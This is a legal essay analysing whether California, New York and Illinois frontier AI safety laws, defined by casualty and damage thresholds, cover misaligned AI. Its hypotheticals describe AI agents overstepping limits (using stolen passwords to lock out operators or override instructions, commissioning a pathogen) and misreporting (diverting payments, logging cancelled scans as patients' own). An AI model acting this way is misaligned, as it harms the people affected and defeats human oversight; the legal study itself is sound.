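# Whether AI laws that define harm by its outcome also cover misaligned AI

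## The laws, the duties and the meaning of misalignment

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Under these laws, a large developer must publish a document describing how it handles the gravest risks from its models, and must tell the state when something has gone badly wrong. Legislators have defined the harm these duties cover mainly by its outcome, as more than a certain number of people dead or badly hurt, or more than a certain sum in damage. A legal definition of this kind is a harm-outcome definition. It is practical because a regulator can count deaths and dollars without settling any dispute about what goes on inside an AI model, although the same number of deaths can come about in very different ways.

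### Misuse, misalignment and malfunction

Suppose that several hundred people in a town fall seriously ill because nobody disinfected their tap water, and that an AI model had a part in it.

In one version, an extortionist breaks into the water utility's control system with the model's help and shuts off disinfection until the town pays. This is misuse, because a person deliberately causes the harm, using the AI system as his tool.

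In another version, the utility has given an AI agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) the job of cutting its electricity bill. The operators keep overriding the agent's settings. The agent finds an administrator's password, locks the operators out and runs the plant with the disinfection off. Nobody at the utility or the developer asked for or wanted this. This is an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend, without a person directing it to do harm.

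A model might instead misread a unit when calculating the dose of disinfectant and arrive at a thousandth of the right amount. That is a plain malfunction, because the model was doing its assigned job but did it badly.

The line between misalignment and malfunction is not sharp. An engineer could reasonably call the lock-out a fault in the agent's training. But the lock-out consists of steps that would look deliberate if a human employee took them, while the misread unit would look like a mistake. This difference matters for statutes that borrow their terms from criminal law. A case can also combine misuse and misalignment. For example, the extortionist's model might go on to attack a second town that he never mentioned.

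Legislators have tended to sort AI risks into two categories. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill separate from the Illinois law treated below, contains a finding that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The finding does not name misalignment, and loss of control presumably counts as a malfunction. The New York legislature adopted a finding in nearly the same words, but it does not mention malicious uses, malfunctions or loss of control. Findings impose no duties, but they help a court decide what an unclear clause was for. New York's finding would give a court little help in deciding whether a clause was meant to cover misalignment.

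### The four state texts

The first bill in the series was Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which tied developers' duties to a defined term, "critical harm". The California legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to implement the group's June 2025 report.

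That bill was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor", and legislators narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited certain reportable incidents to those that result in harm. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, which may explain why that definition now mixes results with kinds of conduct. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports.

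New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, has two versions that are easy to confuse. On 19 December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the version that the legislature had first passed; its text is in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment, S 8828, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with one based on the Californian model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

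Illinois came third. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start later. The engrossed version of the bill, which predates the enacted one, delays the duties to publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit until January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

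### Federal displacement

No federal law has yet overridden any of these laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld certain broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated 29 November, points out that none of the three is a statute. However, pressure can work without a ruling. Colorado replaced its own, broader AI act before any court had decided the suits that the Justice Department and xAI had brought against it.

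The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, comes closest to displacing the state laws. Its section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The state laws cover the same subjects, but the word "new" makes it arguable whether the bar would reach duties that already exist. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have majorities in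 both chambers of the incoming Congress.

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, as of 2 December, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a speaker at the debate, opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. So even some defenders of state power do not expect states to regulate this subject permanently.

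### What the definition triggers

The three enacted laws apply to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million. Nearly every duty refers to one defined term, catastrophic risk.

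The central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the laws define as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer must describe, among other things, how it sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risk from models it runs only internally. That last item includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which is about as close as the list of duties comes to naming misalignment. The wording differs slightly between the states. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

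The laws only partly make assessment a separate duty. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, with the results. It must also send the state a summary of any such assessment of its internal use of models, every three months by default. The California committee stressed that SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for any of this. But a developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized, so its promises there are binding. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois protect employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger arising from it.

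Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and some cases in which developers lose control of a model or a model acts deceptively. California gives developers 15 days after discovery to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to disclose it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

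Illinois adds independent audits. The California working group had recommended third-party assessment, but neither California nor New York kept an audit requirement in its final law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Under the engrossed Illinois text, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency duties, which is narrower than judging whether the model is safe.

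RAISE as first passed forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act drops this duty, which was the strongest of all. The definition of harm would have determined whether a company could release a model, but it now determines what the company must write about and report. New York still bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers names, addresses and owners, not how dangerous the model is.

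The table compares the versions. The reporting deadline and penalties for Illinois come from the engrossed bill.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE, first version | RAISE, amended | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | catastrophic risk | critical harm | catastrophic risk | catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | more than 50 | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 |
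| Damage | more than $1 billion | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | no | no | no | yearly |
| Ban on deploying a model that is too risky | no | yes | no | no |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

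None of the three current laws lets victims sue over a breach of these duties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out a private right of action. Victims have to rely on ordinary liability law, where California has already dealt with one version of the misalignment problem. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that, since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule removes a defence after the harm has occurred but does not tell developers which risks to assess beforehand.

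### Catastrophic risk in four parts

In the codified text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a risk meets SB 53's definition only if it satisfies every element and falls under none of the listed exceptions.

The severity threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Short summaries often get this slightly wrong. The California committee's synopsis mentions only deaths, and La Nación gives the figure as 50 or more, although the statute requires at least 51. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. The harm must also arise "from a single incident", so a model that injured 30 people in each of ten unconnected events would not meet the threshold.

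The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model "will materially contribute to" the deaths or the damage. The developer need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Because development, storage and use count as well as deployment, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer uses it. The framework duties apply before anyone is hurt because the definition concerns a risk.

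The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be one of certain crimes if a human did it (the autonomous-conduct clause); or evading the control of its developer or user (the evading-control clause). The definition is therefore less of a pure outcome test than its reputation suggests, because it excludes a disaster of any size if the model's part in it matches none of the three. European law instead names loss of control as a risk in its own right.

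The exclusions cover risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion for public information seems written for cases where a human reads the information and could have found it elsewhere.

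New York and Illinois adopted this definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking the other two. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, has the same threshold of more than 50 people.

From 1 January 2027, New York's threshold is the same as California's, "more than fifty people". Law firms have given both 50 and 100 for New York, but 100 comes from the first version of the act, which defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people". The amended act repealed that article and uses the lower figure in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also gives the lower figure.

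The severity threshold is met in all three versions of the poisoned town case (the extortionist, the agent that locked out the operators and the misread unit), because several hundred people fall seriously ill in each, which is above the threshold of 50. The requirements for a causal link and for one of the three listed kinds of conduct may be met in some versions and not in others. Does a duty defined by outcome cover a system that causes the outcome without being asked to?

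## How far a definition by outcome is neutral about who causes the harm

The argument that it does is short enough to set out in full.

1. The developer's duty attaches to an outcome, such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage.
2. A misaligned system could cause that outcome.
3. Nothing in the text requires a human wrongdoer.
4. Therefore the duty covers misaligned AI.

If this is right, a legislature can regulate misalignment without mentioning it, much as a ban on polluting a river covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate dumping. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are truer of some laws than others.

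### The outcome and the listed routes to it

The first premise fits SB 1047 best. The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The definition listed three routes to such a harm: a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and crime-like conduct by a model under limited human oversight. It then added "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". Because of this catch-all, a developer could not have escaped the duty by arguing that the definition didn't list the particular way a disaster might happen.

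None of the later texts has a catch-all. RAISE as first passed listed two ways the harm could come about, through a weapon or through unsupervised model conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, and SB 53 lists three kinds of model conduct. The first premise therefore needs correcting for these laws, because their duties attach to an outcome only if it comes about in a listed way.

Coverage also has weaker consequences than it once did, because SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company need not mitigate "in any way" a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. It adds that a company can drop a commitment in its framework by publishing a new version. So even if all three premises hold, step 4 means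 only that SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it deals with misalignment, and the developer may say that it does very little.

### From a possible harm to a foreseeable one

The second premise is empirical, and Californian legislators were already taking it seriously in 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The committee described the bill as a strong framework for oversight in response to that danger. A year later, the governor's working group wrote that evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown even since its March 2025 draft. Senator Wiener quoted the passage in a press release on his California State Senate website. The incidents of 2026, covered in their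 own section below, are better evidence than these expressions of concern.

The laws that states have since enacted, however, SB 53 and two modelled on it, cover only a "foreseeable and material risk", so it is not enough that a model could cause harm. Their definitions leave open who must be able to foresee the risk and how likely it must be. A developer might agree that some future model could poison a town but deny that its current model poses a material risk of doing so.

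A developer can more easily deny that it foresaw harm from misalignment than harm from misuse. Extortionists and terrorists exist, so it can hardly claim that it did not foresee a human attacker, and the open question is how much its model would help one. To foresee an attack that nobody orders, the developer has to know how its model behaves when nobody directs it. Much of that evidence comes from the developer's own tests, so a company that runs few tests will have few warnings. Whether this helps the company in court depends on the legal standard. If "foreseeable" means what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, as it usually does in negligence law, then published findings about other companies' models count against the company, and so does the working group's statement.

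The framework duty partly solves the problem because its wording is looser. The New York State Senate's published text refers to capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and to the "potential for" such risks, so a developer needs a way to look for a risk before anyone knows whether it is foreseeable. The duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk is narrower. Such a risk is by definition foreseeable, so a developer could argue that the duty does not apply to a disaster nobody foresaw. It might still have to report the disaster as a loss of control.

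An earlier draft of SB 53 left less room for such arguments. According to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have required developers to describe how they tested for catastrophic risk from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. This wording made it explicit that misuse was only one of the sources developers would have had to consider. The corresponding list in New York's amended act, which follows the Californian model, does not include this wording.

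### Making a weapon and helping to make one

The third premise depends on wording, and the clauses on weapons show how much a verb can change.

SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE both covered harm "caused or materially enabled" in connection with a model. "Caused" covers a model that does the harm itself, and "materially enabled" covers a model that helps someone else do harm. Both texts also refer to the "creation or use" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Neither phrase names an actor, so the weapon's creator could be a terrorist, a model, or the two working together.

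As first passed, RAISE was in one respect stricter about harm from misalignment than about harm from misuse. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor" counts against the developer only if three further conditions hold. The developer's activities must have been a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct must have been a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The state need not show that these conditions hold if no human intervenes. The amended act has no such rule, and its foreseeability requirement applies to every catastrophic risk, whether or not a human attacker is involved.

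The same early text required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This is another sign that critical harm did not need a human wrongdoer, because the duty would make little sense if only people could cause such harm. SB 1047 had a nearly identical provision.

SB 53's weapons clause is worded differently and covers a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. A model can assist in a task only if someone else is performing it.

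Suppose a drug company uses an AI agent to order supplies and commission outside laboratory work. Nobody asks the agent for anything dangerous, but it pursues an aim its developer never intended. It commissions a pathogen from a contract laboratory under a false description and has a courier deliver the pathogen to an office building, where 300 people fall seriously ill.

SB 1047's weapons clause easily covers this case, because a model has caused the creation and use of a biological weapon, provided that 300 seriously ill people count as "mass casualties". The bill doesn't say how many people that phrase requires. The first version of RAISE also covers the case, since 300 is above its threshold of 100. The developer might argue that the laboratory's staff or the courier were intervening human actors, but "inflicted" does not naturally describe a courier's handling of a sealed box.

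Under SB 53 the answer is less certain. The laboratory made the pathogen to the agent's specification, so the agent arguably gave the laboratory expert-level assistance. The clause requires a human to receive the help but does not require that person to intend harm, so on this reading the third premise holds, but only just.

Suppose the laboratory is fully automated and the agent operates the equipment itself. The agent then assists nobody, so on a natural reading the weapons clause no longer applies. The clause fits less well as the model does more of the work alone. The case would have to fall under the autonomous-conduct clause, because a human who poisoned 300 people would be guilty of assault or murder, or under the evading-control clause. Both have their own conditions. If a manager at the drug company had reviewed and approved the agent's orders every week without understanding them,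 the developer could argue that there was meaningful human oversight, and the autonomous-conduct clause might not apply either.

The drafters may have used three clauses so that each would cover what the others miss, and the definition as a whole does work that way. Coverage of a biological attack by a model acting alone must then come from a clause other than the one about biological weapons. Summaries can hide this. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists "CBRN attacks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the risks that SB 53 covers, which would include such an attack. Davis Wright Tremaine, writing about the Illinois law, more accurately uses the phrase "weapons assistance".

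New York replaced the neutral wording with the narrower one as part of a much larger rewrite of the bill. According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace all of RAISE with California's law or to veto it, and the compromise replaced much of the bill with Californian language. The new weapons clause was part of that language, so it is doubtful that the legislature chose "assistance" to exclude models that act alone.

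None of these laws' definitions explains the word "weapon", which makes it difficult to apply. In ordinary speech, a weapon is something a person makes or uses to hurt others. If an agent had grown the pathogen to test an air filter it was supposed to improve, and the pathogen had escaped, a developer could say that nobody had made a weapon. A terrorist's purpose is usually plain, but experts may disagree about what a misaligned model's purpose was.

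### What SB 1047 covered in a cyberattack

Published accounts disagree on whether SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure covered a model that carries out an attack, or only a model that gives a human attacker instructions.

In June 2024 the clause did not specify who had to cause the harm. The committee's analysis from that month paraphrases critical harm as including mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which appears to describe the bill after amendments in mid-August, mentions only damage "through a model providing precise instructions" for an attack. On that wording, a model that shut down a power grid on its own initiative would fall outside the clause, because it would not have instructed anyone.

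The enrolled bill covers both, since its clause applies to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the amended text of 22 August already had the same words. The summary may reflect wording that lasted only a few days, or it may simply shorten the clause. An article by the trade association ASIS International, *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, repeats the error after the bill's passage, referring only to a model that provides instructions.

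Compared with the June version, the final clause is narrower for misuse than for misalignment. It covers a model that conducts an attack, however it does so, but covers help to a human attacker only if that help consists of precise instructions.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. In the enacted text, a cyberattack counts only if the model engages in it without meaningful human oversight. That wording would probably not cover an extortionist who closely supervised a model while it broke into a water utility, but it would cover a model that broke in unsupervised. The enacted definition is easiest to apply to misuse when the harm involves weapons, and to a system acting alone when it involves a cyberattack.

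### Material contribution

A harm can match one of the listed routes and still fail another part of the definition. The requirement of a material contribution is the easiest part to meet when the model itself does the harm. In a misuse case, the parties would argue about what the attacker could have done without the model. The section-by-section summary of SB 1047 frames the issue as whether "the malicious actor" could have caused the harm anyway, which implies a human attacker even though the bill did not require one.

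In the pathogen case, nobody would have commissioned the pathogen without the agent, and there is no attacker whose alternatives a court would have to consider. The developer could still blame the drug company for letting the agent place orders and failing to check them. New York's amended act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. But a material contribution need not be the only one, so the drug company's carelessness does not by itself take the harm outside the definition.

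### Small thefts and slow deaths

The single-incident requirement causes far more trouble. A model might work as a bookkeeping agent for 400,000 small businesses, each of which runs its own copy. A flaw in its training could lead every copy to divert small payments to accounts that it controls, so that each business loses $3,000 over a year. The total of $1.2 billion is above the threshold in SB 53, but it is unclear whether the losses count as a single incident.

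The developer would say that there were 400,000 incidents, each trivial. The state could reply that the statute defines a frontier model by how a developer trained it, so all the copies are the same model, and one flaw in it produced every theft. This reply shows that there was one model and one cause, but not quite that there was one incident. The state would have a stronger case if the copies had exchanged messages and followed a common plan, because it could then at least point to a coordinated operation.

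The drafting history favours the developer. In July 2025 SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", a phrase that fits the thefts fairly well. By 5 September only "a single incident" remained, according to *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended on that date. A court that compares the two versions may well conclude that the legislature removed the longer phrase to exclude separate acts with a common source. The same round of changes lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50, so the definition covered more single disasters but less of the harm spread across several incidents.

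New York also added a single-incident condition and lowered the injury threshold when it replaced the first version of RAISE. The first version let injuries from unconnected events add up, which the amended act does not. But an explosion that injured 60 people would meet the amended act's threshold, though it would have fallen short of the original one.

Deaths can also accumulate without any event that people would notice. Suppose that a hospital group uses a model to schedule follow-up scans and keep waiting times below a target. The model meets the target by cancelling scans for patients who are unlikely to complain, and it records the cancellations as the patients' own. Over three years, 400 people die of cancers that a scan would have caught in time. That is eight times the threshold of 50, but no single cancellation killed more than 50 people. A lawyer could argue that the incident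 was the model's adoption of the practice, but if the model acquired the tendency in training, there may be no identifiable moment of adoption.

The table shows how the versions would probably treat the two cases.

| Text | Condition on the number of events | Thefts of $1.2 billion | 400 deaths from cancelled scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | none for crime-like conduct | covered | perhaps, as crime-like conduct or under the catch-all |
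| RAISE, first version | none | covered | perhaps, if a human would have committed a crime of recklessness or gross negligence |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | probably covered | perhaps, if the model evaded control or a human would have committed a serious or violent felony |
| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE, Illinois | "a single incident" | probably not covered | probably not covered |

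The single-incident condition applies equally to people and models, but it probably excludes more misalignment than misuse. An attacker who wants a ransom or publicity usually needs a single incident, though fraudsters could use a model to steal many small sums, which the condition might also exclude. A flaw from training is present in every copy of the model and can cause harm whenever the occasion arises, so the damage may be spread over many places and months. A model that avoids detection would spread it further.

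Small thefts still matter under the current laws, because the definition covers the risk of harm, not only harm that has already happened. If copies of a model steal $3,000 at a time, this is some evidence that the model might one day steal a billion dollars at once. A developer that knew of the thefts would struggle to argue that the larger risk was unforeseeable, so its framework should address that risk. But the developer would not have to report the thefts themselves as a catastrophic risk that had materialized. The first version of RAISE would probably have required a report, because the copies acted without any user's request and their conduct was evidence of a greater danger.

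Coverage also depends on what counts as damage. RAISE as first passed referred to "damages to rights in money or property", and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 used nearly the same words. The enacted laws refer to damage to, or loss of, property, and a fall in share price does not count. If a model's intrusion reduced a company's market value by $5 billion but cost only $200 million to repair, the harm would be below the $1 billion threshold. The same would be true if the intruder were human.

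### Other software, public information and federal use

SB 53 excludes harm caused "in combination with other software" only where the model's own contribution was immaterial. Without that limit, the exclusion could remove most misalignment from the law's coverage, because an agent acts almost entirely by sending commands to other software, such as a payment system or the controls of a laboratory robot or water plant. If the model issues a command to lock out the plant's operators and the control software carries it out, the model has contributed materially, and the exclusion does not protect the developer.

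The harder cases involve several models. If a small model, trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model, plans an attack and a frontier model only translates its messages, the exclusion plausibly applies. If twenty models from different developers each take a minor step towards the harm, every developer can say that its own model's part was immaterial, and all of them may be right. SB 1047 was somewhat different. It expressly mentioned "other models", and its test was whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm. A frontier model that had written the code for a harmful smaller model would clearly meet that test. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that writing the code contributed to the harm itself, which it often could.

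The exclusion for public information can also matter to misalignment, in the version of the pathogen case with a staffed laboratory. There the state argues under the weapons clause that the agent assisted the staff by giving them information. If that information was a procedure anyone could find in a journal, the developer could rely on the exclusion. With an automated laboratory, the danger comes from the agent's actions rather than from information it provides, so the exclusion doesn't help the developer. SB 1047's exclusion was slightly different and covered information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. SB 53 requires only that the information be publicly accessible, which arguably excludes more, since a specialist journal may be public without being of much use to an ordinary reader.

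The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" may also cover more than it seems to. A federal agency might lawfully use a model to manage a network, and the model might then attack a hospital's computers without being told to. On a literal reading, the risk comes from a lawful federal activity, so the state law does not apply. On a narrower reading, the attack is not a government activity, because no official chose it. The wording allows either reading, but the narrower one seems better, since the exclusion presumably exists to keep states from interfering with federal decisions.

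### Whether the thresholds are a flaw

Supporters of these laws can answer that legislators meant to exclude most harm. The California committee defended SB 1047 by saying that it would prohibit the use of a model "only in extreme cases", and only for models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It described SB 53 as a "light-touch" measure and quoted a dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*: early rules may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. High thresholds are one response to that dilemma, since they limit special duties to harms so large that nobody would want to wait for one to happen before acting. New York likewise called for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" in its findings.

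Smaller harms are still regulated. The 400,000 businesses could sue under ordinary law, and New York's act states that its duties are additional to those under other laws. The thresholds are also neutral about cause, since 51 deaths count the same whether a terrorist or a model causes them.

This is a persuasive defence of high thresholds in general, but a less persuasive one of the particular thresholds in SB 53. If heavier duties call for higher thresholds, SB 1047 should have had the higher threshold for damage, because it required a shutdown capability and audits and banned dangerous releases. But SB 1047 set its threshold at $500 million, while SB 53, which mostly requires documents and reports, sets its threshold at more than $1 billion.

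Proportionality doesn't explain the single-incident condition either, because thefts of $1.2 billion are on the same scale whether they happen in one night or over a year. A practical argument for the condition is that a reporting deadline needs a start date, which a slow harm may not have. But California's current deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, regardless of when the harm began, and the July 2025 draft used the same deadline while also covering a "scheme, or course of conduct."

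## Clauses on conduct without human oversight

The autonomous-conduct clause is the part of SB 53 that most plainly covers a model acting alone. It applies when a frontier model, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Legislators rewrote the clause several times between March 2024 and September 2025, and their changes affected which misaligned systems it covers.

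### How the clause took shape

The clause began in SB 1047. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the March version covered a model that acted autonomously and caused $500 million or more in damage, if its conduct would be "criminal if done by a human". The committee still thought the bill's central focus was the harm that powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors". The bill barred developers from training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The matching rule on release mentioned only an individual. If a developer discovered after training that its model might attack a power grid unprompted, that rule would not have stopped the developer from putting the model on sale.

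The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection closed this gap in June 2024. Its version banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm", without mentioning who might use it. The committee said it changed the wording because "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try not to release a dangerous model. It gave no reason for dropping the reference to an individual, so the broadening may have been partly accidental.

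Another amendment shows that the committee did consider machines acting alone. The earlier definition counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee objected that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could have used a knife himself. Comparing a model with what a human could do without it makes sense only when a human causes the harm with the model's help.

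The June version of the clause covered autonomous conduct that would be a serious or violent felony "if undertaken by a human with the requisite mental state". The version that both houses passed at the end of August omitted the words "autonomously" and "requisite mental state". FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists three rounds of amendments between the two versions, one in July and two in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the August changes in detail but does not mention this clause.

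| Text | Human involvement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | model acts "autonomously" | anything criminal if a human did it |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | model acts "autonomously" | serious or violent felonies |
| SB 1047, enrolled | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding them |
| RAISE, first version | "no meaningful human intervention" | the same kinds of crime, under New York law |
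| SB 53, July 2025 | "limited human intervention" | extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies |
| SB 53, enacted | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft |

Dropping "autonomously" matters because the word describes how the model acts, whereas "limited human oversight" describes how people supervise it. If someone orders an agent to burn down a warehouse and then leaves it unsupervised, the agent has little oversight but is not acting on its own initiative. The later wording therefore covers some misuse as well as misalignment. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the enacted clause to "Autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft", which brings back the older, narrower meaning.

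SB 53's drafters made the clause stricter in September 2025 by replacing "limited" with "no meaningful". The Assembly committee listed the latest amendments but did not mention this change in its entry on definitions. Senator Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters, so the stricter wording may have come from the governor's office, from industry or from Wiener himself.

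The committee was clearer about why autonomy mattered. In its July analysis of the draft, it warned that a frontier model could "become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure". In both July and September, it wrote that models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting", and so might commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. A committee analysis does not bind a court, but these passages make it hard to argue that the clause was meant only for criminals who use AI as a tool.

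### When oversight is meaningful

None of the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces explains "meaningful" or specifies whose oversight counts. Since "no meaningful" applies to oversight, intervention and supervision alike, any one of them is enough to take the conduct outside SB 53's clause. If a person watched closely but never stepped in, the conduct would therefore fall outside that clause. It would still have been covered by RAISE as first passed, because watching is not intervention.

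Suppose a grid company has an AI agent clear a backlog of tests on its protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when a fault occurs. The engineer who sets the task tells the agent not to touch relays on live lines. To finish much sooner, the agent uses another employee's saved password to put every relay into test mode at once. A tree then falls on a line, no relay disconnects it, and the fault spreads until the whole region loses power.

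The engineer did not oversee the agent's conduct merely by setting its goal. Somebody starts every AI system, so the clause would hardly ever apply if giving a system a task counted as meaningful oversight. The committee's phrase "minimal or no human prompting" supports this reading, because it allows for a model that acts by itself after some prompting. The argument weakens as the instruction gets closer to the harmful act. If the engineer had told the agent to put all the relays into test mode, the developer could argue much more plausibly that a human had supervised the conduct.

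An AI model that monitors the agent does not provide human oversight, though a person who receives its alerts may provide some. A technician whose screen shows only how many tests are complete cannot tell how the agent is completing them. A sensible test would be whether someone could see what the agent was doing, understand it, and stop it in time. The technician fails this test, as does a manager who reads the complete log the next morning.

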